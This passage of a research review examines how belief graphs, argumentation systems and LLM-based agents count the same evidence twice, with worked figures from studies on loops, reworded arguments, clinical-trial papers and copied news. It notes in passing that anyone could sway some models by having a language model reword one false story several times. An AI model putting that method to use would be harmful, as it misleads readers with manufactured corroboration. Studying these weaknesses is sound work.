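The only solution is 0.47 for A and 0.28 for B. The condition for convergence holds, and any starting point leads to this solution. But B has no evidence of its own, so the entire rise in A from 0.30 to 0.47 comes from A's prior. The first pass around the loop adds 0.108 to A, the second adds 0.039, and so on. A belief with an equally good report but no loop would stay at 0.30, so an agent comparing the two would trust A more for no good reason.

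Nikooroo and Engel say their design avoids "trust double-counting" because a source's credibility affects only the prior, never the strength of a link. This prevents one kind of double counting, but the prior still passes around loops in the graph. In one proof, they write the answer as a sum over paths of every length, including paths that return to their starting point.

The system then looks for "reasoning zones", groups of high-confidence beliefs in which an agent can safely use ordinary logic. A zone must not contain a cycle with an odd number of contradictions. A loop in which beliefs only support each other has no contradictions, so it is allowed.

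The experiments used artificial graphs and set each belief's prior from the total weight of support it gave to other beliefs. A and B would therefore both start at 1 and stay there, even without outside evidence. In graphs of 2,000 beliefs with three hidden groups of 200, the system recovered the groups with an F1 score of about 0.10 to 0.13, while a standard clustering method that ignores contradictions scored 0.85 to 0.90. No experiment compared the system's confidence in a belief with whether the belief was true.

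### Discounting similar arguments

Leila Amgoud and Victor David (2020) address repeated arguments in *An Adjustment Function For Dealing With Similarities*. They start from the observation that two arguments often overlap, which Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues had also made in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*. Amgoud and David use the example of someone who thinks they can afford to rent an apartment. One objection is that a car loan would leave them too little money. Another is that they may adopt a dog, and the landlord forbids pets. A third objection about a different pet would largely repeat the one about the dog.

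Before the usual calculation, their method weakens attackers according to how similar they are to each other. The formula they build on, weighted h-Categorizer, divides an argument's base score by 1 plus the sum of its attackers' strengths. Two attackers of strength 1 therefore reduce a base score of 1 to 1/3. If the attackers are identical and the method counts them as one, the result is 1/2. Amgoud and David (2021), in *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, found that earlier versions of the adjustment violated some reasonable requirements, and proposed new versions.

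The published method discounts attackers, but the same idea could apply to supporters. This would be difficult because the method measures what arguments have in common, while double counting depends on where they came from. In *Measuring Similarity between Logical Arguments*, for example, Amgoud and David compare arguments as logical proofs, each with premises and a conclusion.

Two auditors who examine a firm's accounts independently may write the same sentence. If each report favours A by 3 to 1, the probability of A should rise from 0.50 to 0.90, but ignoring the second report because it resembles the first would leave it at 0.75. An analyst may also tell one journalist about the firm's cash and another about its unpaid bills. The two stories would look different, so the second would be discounted very little, even if both rest on the same mistake. Checking for similarity would also miss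 the loop between A and B, because they are different claims. Similarity is therefore useful for finding possible copies, but an agent still needs to know where the reports came from to decide whether to discount them.

### Argument trees written by language models

People once had to build argument graphs by hand, but language models can now write the arguments. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) ask a model for arguments for and against a claim, and optionally for arguments about those arguments. The model gives each argument a base score, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength. The system answers "true" if that strength is above 0.5. This is meant to let users see why the system gave an answer and challenge a particular argument or score.

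The system's graphs must be trees, with exactly one path from each argument to the claim, so they can't contain loops. They also can't show that two arguments share a source. If one analyst's verdict supports two news stories, the verdict must appear twice, as though it came from two analysts.

The strength calculation doesn't discount repetition either. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, with one argument for it at 0.70 and one against it at 0.85. Its strength is 0.43, so the answer is "false". If the model writes the supporting argument twice in different words, the strength rises to 0.53 and the answer becomes "true". Freedman and colleagues suggest that the system could consider originality when deciding how many arguments to generate, which might reduce this risk.

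In their tests on three sets of claims, the system performed about as well as asking the model directly or having it reason step by step. It did worse in a later comparison. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) used 2,186 true-or-false questions about debates and discussions, such as whether one side had won. The system answered 65.7% correctly with one level of arguments and 64.6% with two, compared with 74.4% for a model asked directly.

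Han and colleagues' own method, Qnt-Arg, scored 78.4%. It also uses trees and DF-QuAD, but it bases the arguments on what the debaters said, and it can use a second model's verdict on the debate as the claim's base score. Accuracy fell to 74.8% with a neutral base score of 0.5, so much of the gain came from the second model's verdict, which was 77.0% accurate on its own.

That verdict and the arguments come from the same transcript, so Qnt-Arg may count some of the debate twice. When the second model was already at least 80% confident, adding the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Double counting or poor arguments could explain the net increase in errors.

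### Graphs of retrieved evidence

Arguments can form loops when they are passages from a search. ArgRAG, an earlier system that Han and colleagues also tested, links passages to each other as well as to the claim, and calculates scores with quadratic energy. Every passage has a base score of 0.5. If two passages support a claim whose base score is also 0.5, the claim's score rises to 0.75. If the passages also support each other, their scores each rise to 0.65 and the claim's rises to 0.81, even though the passages may agree only because one was copied from the other.

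With ten passages per question, ArgRAG was 68.7% accurate on one set of fact-checking questions and 62.3% on another. A model that simply read the passages scored 78.2% and 78.0%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, was due to loops.

Han and colleagues' alternative, Qlt-Arg, leaves support out of the graph. When two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other, so attacks can't form loops. A language model then receives all the passages, their credibility scores, and a list of the passages in the grounded set. Repeated passages can't strengthen each other in the graph, but the repetition could still sway the model.

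In one example, the question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news report's headline described a burn, but its body attributed the tear to vomiting. Qlt-Arg treated the headline and the body as separate arguments, and the body prevailed because its credibility score was higher (0.62 against 0.40), so the model correctly answered "no". Splitting the report helped because its parts disagreed. If they had agreed, the model would have received two supporting passages from one source.

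The grounded set contained every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the set of questions, so it gave the model no basis for preferring some passages over others. Han and colleagues therefore also tried using the method only when the grounded set excluded at least one passage. Accuracy was then 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points higher than when the model just read the passages.

### CHAL

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) apply argument graphs to questions without agreed answers, such as whether free will exists. In their system, CHAL, several language-model agents with different philosophical outlooks challenge each other, and another model judges each exchange. Every agent keeps a graph in which definitions support assumptions and evidence, which support claims, which support a thesis.

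The graph can't contain loops. If an agent believes both A and B, it can use A to support B or B to support A, but not both. No node may be stronger than the weakest node it depends on, so repeating a piece of evidence can't raise this limit. Adding a second, independent piece can't raise it either.

The thesis follows a different rule. By default, with n active claims,

thesis strength = average claim strength × n/(n + 1).

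One claim of strength 0.8 gives the thesis a strength of 0.40. Two such claims give 0.53, and four give 0.64. The formula doesn't account for whether the claims are independent, so an agent can strengthen its thesis by splitting one claim into several or restating it. CHAL may encourage this, because it shows each agent how much its thesis would gain from another claim. Opponents can attack a redundant claim, but such a claim may still be easy to defend.

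A node also gains a small, fixed amount of strength each time it survives a challenge, up to a limit. This is reasonable if each challenge tests something new. But several agents may raise much the same objection, and the rule as stated strengthens the node each time.

Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates of five rounds for each setting in their main experiments, using OpenAI's o4-mini for every role. In debates about free will, an empiricist did better than a supernaturalist when the judge assessed arguments on logic alone or on logic and ethics together, but the supernaturalist did better when the judge considered only ethics. Adding a third agent made each agent's final beliefs vary less between debates. The judge's standards strongly affected the outcome, but the experiments had no correct answers to compare against, so they can't show whether a thesis strength of 0.64 is too high.

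## Belief graphs written by language models

Language models often contradict themselves when asked about many related statements. Several research groups have built systems that record a model's answers, link them, and use the links to correct its mistakes or decide how far to trust it. A model usually supplies the statements, the links and the judgements of evidence, so errors throughout the graph can come from the same source.

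### Making beliefs consistent

BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, stored a model's true-or-false answers to simple factual statements and its confidence in each. The researchers supplied weighted rules linking the statements, such as the rule that all birds have wings. A constraint solver then looked for the set of answers that kept the most total weight, reversing answers that conflicted strongly with the rest. In 2023, Kassner and colleagues introduced REFLEX, in which the model itself writes the supporting statements and rules, working backwards from each possible answer to a question.

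Both systems are designed to make beliefs consistent, which is different from counting each piece of evidence once. Their solvers choose answers for the whole graph together, so a loop of beliefs that support each other doesn't raise confidence with each pass. If A (the firm is short of cash) and B (it is paying suppliers late) imply each other, the solver marks both true or both false, whichever overrides less of the model's original confidence.

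But copies do affect the result. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 that a firm is short of cash and 0.9 that it can easily pay its bills, with a rule that they can't both be true. If the penalty for overriding a belief equals the model's confidence in it, the solver overrides the first belief, because 0.6 is less than 0.9. If a reworded copy of the first belief is added, overriding both versions would carry a penalty of 1.2, so the solver overrides the belief that the firm can pay instead.

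### Belief Tree Propagation

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, object that such methods treat a model's confidence as calibrated, which it generally isn't. Their method treats each confidence score as an unreliable measurement of whether a statement is true.

Hou and colleagues' method has the model write related statements beneath the statement under test, forming a tree. The model may split the statement into separate facts, write premises for or against it, or write possible corrections to it. It repeats this for the new statements until the tree reaches a set depth. A second model, which detects entailment and contradiction, determines how each premise or correction relates to the statement above it. Hou and colleagues use separate data to estimate how strong the links are and how reliable the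 first model's scores are. Belief propagation then passes the evidence from all the scores up to the statement under test.

In one of their examples, a model gives a confidence of only 0.1 to the true statement that a star's mass and energy determine its temperature. It gives 0.9 to a statement that follows from this one and 0.1 to a statement that contradicts it. To see how the correction works, suppose that a score of 0.9 counts as 3-to-1 evidence for a statement, that a score of 0.1 counts as 3-to-1 evidence against it, and that each link has the same 0.8-to-0.2 strength as in the earlier examples. The first statement's own score gives it a probability of 0.25, or odds of 1/3. Each of the other two statements multiplies these odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Together they raise the odds to 1.15 and the probability to 0.53.

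This calculation requires errors in the scores to be independent, and Hou and colleagues assume that errors are sporadic. If both of the other scores came from the same belief about stars, the second would add no evidence, and the probability should be 0.38. A tree prevents loops between statements, but several branches can still depend on the same fact.

Another of their examples shows how easily this can happen. To test the false claim that water can freeze at −40°C at the top of Mount Everest, the model writes two premises against it. The first is that low pressure can lower water's boiling point but not its freezing point, and the second is that low pressure doesn't change the properties that determine the freezing point. These are nearly the same claim, and a model that was wrong about one would probably be wrong about the other. The method can allow for statements that tend to be true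 together, because it assigns a joint probability to all the statements directly beneath another. But it assumes that each score depends only on whether its own statement is true, so it can't represent a misconception that distorts several scores.

The corrections create a more direct double count. When the model writes corrected versions of a statement, it may repeat the original. The method gives every correction a score of 1 without querying the model, so the model's assessment of a repeated statement counts twice, once as the statement's own score and again through the correction.

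Hou and colleagues report improvements of 3% to 9% over earlier methods at telling true statements from false ones. These results measure how well the method ranks statements, not how well calibrated its probabilities are. Running belief propagation over the outputs of several models might help with errors specific to one model. But the earlier estimate that ten model judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones suggests that different models also tend to share mistakes.

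### Graphs of sampled solutions

Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, estimate confidence in answers to reasoning problems. They have a model solve the same problem ten times, make each step of each solution a node, and link each step to the next. Another model looks for equivalent steps in different solutions, and two-way links join those. None of the links has a numerical strength.

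Loops appeared in fewer than 5% of the graphs, mainly because the second model had wrongly judged two steps to be equivalent. The researchers removed them by deleting some of the links between solutions. A loop could also arise without any mistake, if one solution derives x and then y while another derives y and then x. Deleting a link would then remove the loop but hide that the two solutions share a step.

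Shared steps can have a large effect on PathWeight, one of the three formulas that Zhang and colleagues propose. PathWeight merges equivalent steps into a single node, weighted by the number of steps merged. For each answer, it multiplies the weights along each path to that answer, adds the products, and divides by the total for all answers.

Suppose three solutions reach answer A and one reaches answer B, each in two steps. If the three solutions share no steps, A has three paths of weight 1 and gets a confidence of 3/4 (0.75). If all three use the same two steps, A has one path of weight 3 × 3 = 9 and gets 9/10 (0.90). With three shared steps, it would get 27/28 (0.96). PathWeight therefore assigns an answer higher confidence when solutions reach it by the same steps than when they reach it by different ones. This is odd, because Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that many diverse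 paths make an answer more likely to be right.

PathWeight was nevertheless better calibrated than a simple count of how many solutions agreed. With a small Llama model on a set of mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.4 percentage points for PathWeight and 18.2 for the count. A recurring step may indicate that the model can solve the problem, or it may be a mistake the model makes every time. The experiments don't distinguish between the two.

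### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether an agent has completed its task, using only a record of what the agent did. A language model breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims that must all be true. It then lists relevant observations from the record and attaches each one to one or more of the smallest claims, labelling each link by whether the observation supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. In a separate call for each of these claims, a model reads the attached evidence and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The system multiplies these estimates to get its confidence that the agent succeeded.

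The claims form a tree, so they can't support each other in a loop. But one observation can affect several estimates, and multiplying those estimates treats the claims as independent. Suppose an agent repairs a program, and one test run is the only evidence both that the bug is gone and that nothing else broke. If the model assigns each claim a probability of 0.8 because the test may not have run properly, the product is 0.64. But if both claims are true exactly when the test ran properly, the probability that both are true should be 0.8. With five such claims, the product would be 0.33, while the correct probability would still be 0.8.

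Double counting makes the system underconfident in this case, because it counts one doubt several times. King and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that other kinds of dependence can make the product too high. If a system gives two claims a probability of 0.8 each, and how they depend on each other is unknown, the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80.

Some results look like this kind of underconfidence. When GPT-5.6 Sol built and scored the graphs, its average confidence on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a collection of office tasks, was 0.15, although the agents succeeded 39% of the time. With Qwen-3.8 27B, a smaller model, average confidence was 0.39.

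King and colleagues also had three models check 300 graphs for neighbouring claims that entailed or contradicted each other. Between 3% and 23% of neighbouring pairs did, depending on the tasks, the model that built the graphs and the model that checked them. Such pairs were rarest on the office tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was furthest below the success rate, so they probably don't explain most of that gap. The check couldn't detect when two different claims rested on the same observation.

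Multiplication still worked better than most alternatives. King and colleagues compared several rules on the same graphs, using development tasks and the smaller model:

| Rule for combining the estimates | Calibration error, office tasks | Calibration error, programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Lowest estimate | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Belief Tree Propagation's learned model | 0.25 | 0.07 |

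Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and success rate. The advantage of multiplying the probabilities doesn't show that the claims were independent. Language models tend to be overconfident when they state probabilities, and multiplying lowers the estimate, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

### The Belief Engine

An agent that learns over time has to keep a running total of the evidence, and it may encounter the same argument more than once. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to handle this when simulating people who debate a single proposition. The system stores arguments for and against the proposition but doesn't link them to each other. A language model extracts the arguments from each message, and a model or a trained classifier rates the strength of each from 0 to 1.

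Each argument in favour multiplies the odds on the proposition by

1 + strength × uptake,

and each argument against divides them by the same amount. The researcher sets the uptake, which controls how open the agent is to new arguments. An argument of strength 0.8 with an uptake of 0.5 has a ratio of 1.4, so it moves an undecided agent from 0.50 to 0.58. If the agent hears the argument three times and counts it each time, it reaches 0.73, and after five times it reaches 0.84.

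To prevent this, the system uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to compare each new argument with those already in use on the same side. If two arguments are similar enough, only the stronger one counts. When Yang and colleagues repeated equivalent arguments three and five times, the agent's position didn't change. They note that this test doesn't show how well the filter would recognise duplicates in general.

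Like the similarity-based discounts for argument graphs, the filter ignores where an argument came from, so it can discard an independent report and keep several points from one source. In one experiment, the system extracted an average of 6.34 claims from each message. Six arguments, each with a ratio of 1.4, would together multiply the odds by 7.5, even if the speaker took them all from one article.

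In the simulated debates, two opposing agents that split messages up in this way ended 1.09 points closer together than two that stored each message as one argument, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 2. Yang and colleagues point out that the larger number of contributions could explain the difference.

The agent could also reinforce its own beliefs in a loop. It writes its messages from the arguments in its memory, and the formula gives its own arguments the same weight as its opponent's. A reworded version of an old argument could therefore count as new support unless the filter caught it.

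The design addresses some other kinds of double counting. In one version, the researcher sets the agent's starting opinion directly, and the system leaves the arguments behind that opinion out of the sum so they don't count twice. The current version also recalculates the total from the arguments still in use. An earlier version only added to the total, so an argument kept its influence even after a stronger form of the same argument replaced it.

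When Yang and colleagues used the system to reconstruct how people's opinions had changed in real online discussions, removing the filter slightly reduced the error. This may be because people give weight to repetition, as Enke and Zimmermann's subjects did. If so, a filter that makes an agent more rational could also make it less accurate at simulating people.

### A belief layer that forgets

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that doesn't check for repeated evidence. An agent's opinion consists of two counts, α for one side of a question and β for the other, and its confidence in the first side is α/(α + β). When the agent hears a comment, a language model rates how strongly the comment favours the first side, as a number e between 0 and 1. The agent then adds e to α and 1 − e to β. An agent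 that starts with larger counts is more stubborn, because each comment changes its confidence less.

Before adding each comment, the agent also cuts the weight of everything it has learned since the start by 30%. This limits the effect of repetition but doesn't remove it. The table shows an agent that starts with both counts at 1 and keeps hearing a comment rated 0.9, alongside the earlier example from the Belief Engine.

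| Rule | Heard once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Engine, filter off | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Belief Engine, filter on | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Belief layer, no forgetting | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Belief layer, with forgetting | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The forgetting agent's belief never rises above 0.75, however often the comment recurs. Without forgetting, it would approach 0.90. But the agent forgets independent evidence at the same rate as copies, so its belief would also stay at or below 0.75 after a long series of separate reports, each rated 0.9.

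### A belief state in words

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), a language model carries out the whole update, without a formula for getting from the evidence to the probability. Kevin Murphy, who was also the first author of the 1999 tests of loopy belief propagation, built an agent that searches the web and estimates the probability of future events. At each step, the model writes a new belief state containing a probability, the main evidence for and against, and open questions.

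No rule determines whether this agent counts a repeated argument again. The model may identify the argument as one already on its list, or it may treat the second appearance as confirmation, and the written record doesn't always show which happened. In one run, the agent had to predict whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date. Its probability stayed at 0.65 for several steps, then fell to 0.28 at the last step with no new search result. According to Murphy, the model had combined two existing concerns about the site's maps, which someone would have to edit by hand. The forecast moved in the right direction, since the name didn't appear in time. But the probabilities alone don't show whether the model was finally taking a concern into account or counting it twice.

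Murphy compared this agent with an explicit version of Bayes' rule on the same evidence for 80 questions. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it weren't. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating and used the ratio of the two in place of a likelihood ratio. Murphy then raised every ratio to a power, because search results often depend on each other and would otherwise count for too much. A power of 1 treats the results as independent, and a power of 0 ignores them.

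Murphy tried eight versions of the rule, which differed in how much of the earlier evidence the model saw when it rated a new result. The best power was between 0 and 0.35 in all of them. At 0.35, three results of 3 to 1 have a combined ratio of 3.17, which is about right if they are copies of one result. Three independent results should have a combined ratio of 27, and a single result of 3 to 1 counts as only 1.47. A fixed power therefore can't correct for double counting without also weakening evidence that deserves full weight. The low values may reflect poor ratings as well as dependence, and Murphy chose them using the same questions he used to measure the results.

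The agent that updated in words was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.083 compared with 0.093 to 0.126 for the explicit versions. This suggests that the model was better at weighing the evidence as a whole than at rating one result at a time, but the comparison doesn't measure how often either method counted the same evidence twice.

Another of Murphy's experiments comes closer to that question. In the standard version, the model receives its earlier search results along with every belief state it has written about them, so one finding may appear many times. In a shorter version, it receives only the latest belief state and the latest result. On 92 questions, the shorter version scored 2.4 points higher on a 100-point index of forecasting accuracy, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.2 to 4.4, so the repetition may have lowered accuracy somewhat or not at all.

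### Opinions that come back

None of these studies directly measures how much confidence a loop of supporting beliefs adds. Most of the systems rule out such loops, remove them or have no links between beliefs, so their experiments could not measure this. The nearest evidence comes from the simulations by Akbar and colleagues, in which opinions circulate between agents.

Twenty agents discussed transport policy in a fictional town for 20 rounds, and each agent heard all the others. A language model turned each agent's opinion into a comment, then rated the comment for the listeners. The agents received no facts about the town, so they heard only each other's opinions, which increasingly consisted of what they had heard earlier.

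When the agents were very easy to persuade, they should have settled near their average starting opinion of 0.50. They did with GPT-5.4, but they settled at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01, close to unanimous certainty, with Llama 4 Scout. Akbar and colleagues trace this to small, consistent distortions in how the models expressed or read opinions. With Claude, for example, an opinion of 0.35 reached the listeners as 0.24. The listeners moved towards the distorted figure and passed it on in their own comments with further distortion.

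Stubborn agents mostly avoided this drift, because forgetting pulled them back towards their starting opinions after every comment. This limits the damage from a repeated error, but it would also hold back an agent that received good evidence against a wrong starting opinion.

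## Clinical-trial publications and copied news reports

Most systems that answer questions from documents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for relevant documents and gives them to a language model to answer from. These systems don't build a belief graph, so the model has to work out which documents are independent. Clinical trials and news reports are good tests of this because researchers can often establish which publications come from the same source.

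### Two papers from one trial

A large clinical trial usually produces a main report, then further papers on particular groups of patients, side effects or longer-term outcomes. The later papers can add useful detail, but they come from the same trial. If that trial happened to enrol patients who were unusually likely to improve, every paper has the same flaw. A second paper about the same trial should therefore usually add much less confidence than a second trial of equal strength.

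Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models make this distinction. They built 14 test cases, which they call clinical families. Each has a fixed medical claim, some initial evidence and several possible additions. Before running any model, they used publication and trial records to establish how each addition related to the initial evidence. Five families test only whether a model can distinguish a new trial from a new paper about an old trial. Six test whether it detects evidence that concerns the wrong patients or contradicts the claim, and three combine these problems.

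In one family, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces how often adults with episodic migraine have migraines. The initial evidence is the main report of a trial called STRIVE. Possible additions include a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of ARISE, a separate trial.

The researchers tested each model with two kinds of call, each in a fresh conversation without access to its earlier answers. In a recognition call, the model was given the initial evidence and both additions, and had to pick the addition that contributed independent evidence. In an aggregation call, it was given the initial evidence with one addition and had to judge how well they supported the claim. Its answer to this call included a field for marking independent corroboration. The researchers repeated every call five times, and ran the recognition calls with the additions in both orders.

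GPT-5.5 picked ARISE in all 10 recognition calls, but it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all 5 aggregation calls that included it. It did the same in two other families, on treatments for asthma and kidney disease.

GPT-5.5's errors were specific to new papers about a trial it had already seen. It never treated the evidence as having grown in 45 calls where nothing was added or the addition was an exact repeat. It also ignored evidence about the wrong patients or treatment in 15 of 15 calls, and registered opposing evidence in 15 of 15.

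The difference between the two kinds of call may partly come from their instructions. The recognition prompt defined independent evidence and excluded follow-ups and subgroup analyses of the same trial. The standard aggregation prompt had no definition, so GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent" to mean a separate publication. The main measure was a yes-or-no mark, so the experiment doesn't show how much confidence the second paper added.

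Krishna and colleagues later added two provenance families, on HIV and lung cancer, where they also tried an aggregation prompt that told the model to group reports by trial before judging them. GPT-5.5's errors fell from 4 of 5 to 0 of 5 in each family, and the model still credited the separate trial every time. The prompt came with study identifiers, which may have helped as well as the instruction. But in the kidney-disease family, a general rule that papers from one trial don't independently corroborate each other was enough to cut errors from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5.

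The other four models were much smaller, and their results were mixed:

| Model | Original families where it always recognised the separate trial | Errors with standard prompt (HIV, lung cancer) | Errors with grouping (HIV, lung cancer) | Rejected outputs, out of 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 4/5, 4/5 | 0/5, 0/5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 of 3 | 5/5, 5/5 | 5/5, 5/5 | 70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 3 | 5/5, 5/5 | 5/5, 5/5 | 150 |
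| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 3 | 0/5, 5/5 | 0/5, none valid | 155 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1 of 3 | none valid, 5/5 | none valid, 0/5 | 140 |

Gemma and Llama were right in exactly 5 of 10 recognition calls in each of the three original families, which is the score a model would get by always choosing the same letter. The researchers rejected outputs that broke the required format, for example by misquoting a passage, and this left several comparisons without data.

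The sample is also small. Making the same call five times shows that a model's answer is stable, but it still tests only one case. The researchers chose the families to make the contrast clear, so the results can't show how often the error occurs across medical questions.

### Copied and reworded news

Metales and colleagues looked at 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches, such as pages with the same login text.

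To test how models treat such copies, the researchers wrote 80 false claims about invented people and presented them in reports from invented outlets. Four models judged whether each claim was true. When shown no report, they accepted almost none of the claims. They also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they had little evidence besides the reports. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim. For the last column, the researchers added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

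| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

A judge that counted sources correctly would have the same acceptance rate for one report as for any number of copies of it. Llama and phi4 were far from this. The increases from one report to three copies were not statistically significant for the Gemini models, and Flash's rate had little room to increase.

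Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, because it accepted 93% of claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. When the three copies all came from one outlet, acceptance fell to 0% for Llama and 62% for phi4. Llama seems to treat the number of outlets as a sign of independence, which fails whenever several outlets print the same story.

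Rewording made the problem worse for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. This is not necessarily a mistake, because separate reporters do use different words. But anyone could exploit it by having a language model reword one story several times.

The warning note had no significant effect on Llama or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. It accepted 64% of claims from one unlabelled report, but none when three copies came with the note. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, Pro chose it every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was inconsistent, accepting 79% of claims when the note accompanied three copies and 20% when it accompanied ten.

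A table that listed the same wire-story number beside each report, without any instruction, worked better than the note for two models. Acceptance of three copies fell to 42% for Llama and 49% for Flash, and was 1% for Pro and 88% for phi4.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

Since two of the judges ignored the note, Metales and colleagues also tried showing the judge only one report from each group of copies. They treated a later report as a reworded copy if less than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations were missing from an earlier report.

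To test this, they inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. A judge decided which claims another model should learn.

| False claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama, all reports | Llama, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or near copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Reworded, with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |

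The result in the first row, unlike the others, is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those groups of copies. Removing copies also lowered the share of true claims the judges accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama. Repetition had led Llama to accept true claims as well as false ones.

One missed copy can undo much of the benefit, because the judge then sees what look like two sources. If each of ten reworded copies independently has a 9% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. In practice the misses were concentrated in a few stories, so most groups had none.

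The method is much weaker on ordinary journalism. When reporters rewrite an agency story or a press release, they usually add names and figures of their own. The test caught only 11 of 63 such articles. It also can't detect sources that agree on a false story without copying each other, and in that case it barely changed the number of false claims accepted.

### Repetition compared with better or more varied evidence

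Repetition can also outweigh a model's preference for more credible sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, company or other subject. The models generally preferred a table from a government agency to one from a social-media user. The researchers then strengthened the social-media side in three ways and measured the average change in the models' preference:

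- When the same user's table appeared twice, the preference moved by 30 percentage points.
- When two users each posted the table, it moved by 34 points.
- When the table appeared once but named both users as its source, it moved by 6 points.

Repeating the text had nearly the same effect whether it came from one user or two, and all 13 models ended up favouring the social-media answer. Adding a second user made little difference unless the text was also repeated. The models therefore gave too much weight to a copy and perhaps too little to a second source.

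Telling the models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with a repeated table as it had given without one. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79%. The models had to choose an answer immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning first would help.

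*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with web passages on both sides. To compare repetition with variety, Naphade used 200 of the questions and gave each model up to ten passages that opposed its initial answer, either different passages or rewordings of a single one.

| Model | Changed its answer, different passages | Changed its answer, one passage reworded |
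|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

When a model did change its answer, it needed fewer passages if they were different than if they were rewordings. Llama needed an average of 1.27 different passages, compared with 1.67 rewordings. Different passages were more effective when there were only one or two, but rewordings became the more effective of the two as the number grew.

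Some of this difference may have causes other than repetition. Most of the web passages offered weak evidence, and a language model wrote the rewordings, which may have been clearer than the originals. The different passages may also have shared sources. The effect was smaller when the model first saw one passage on each side. In that setup, Llama gave relatively more weight to different passages, though some smaller models still responded more to rewordings.

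Models seem to discount exact repeats more easily than copies that look different. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested gave exact repeats much less weight than their response to a single message would predict. GPT-5.5 also handled exact repeats correctly in the medical study. Copies that look different are therefore likely to be the larger problem for strong models, and are also harder for software to remove.

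### Confidence with and without retrieval

Retrieval generally makes answers more accurate, but a model may become confident for the wrong reasons. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared models with and without web search on 783 factual questions that didn't require up-to-date information, and the models gave a confidence level with each answer. The figures below come from tests in August 2026.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Calibration error without search | Calibration error with search |
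|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

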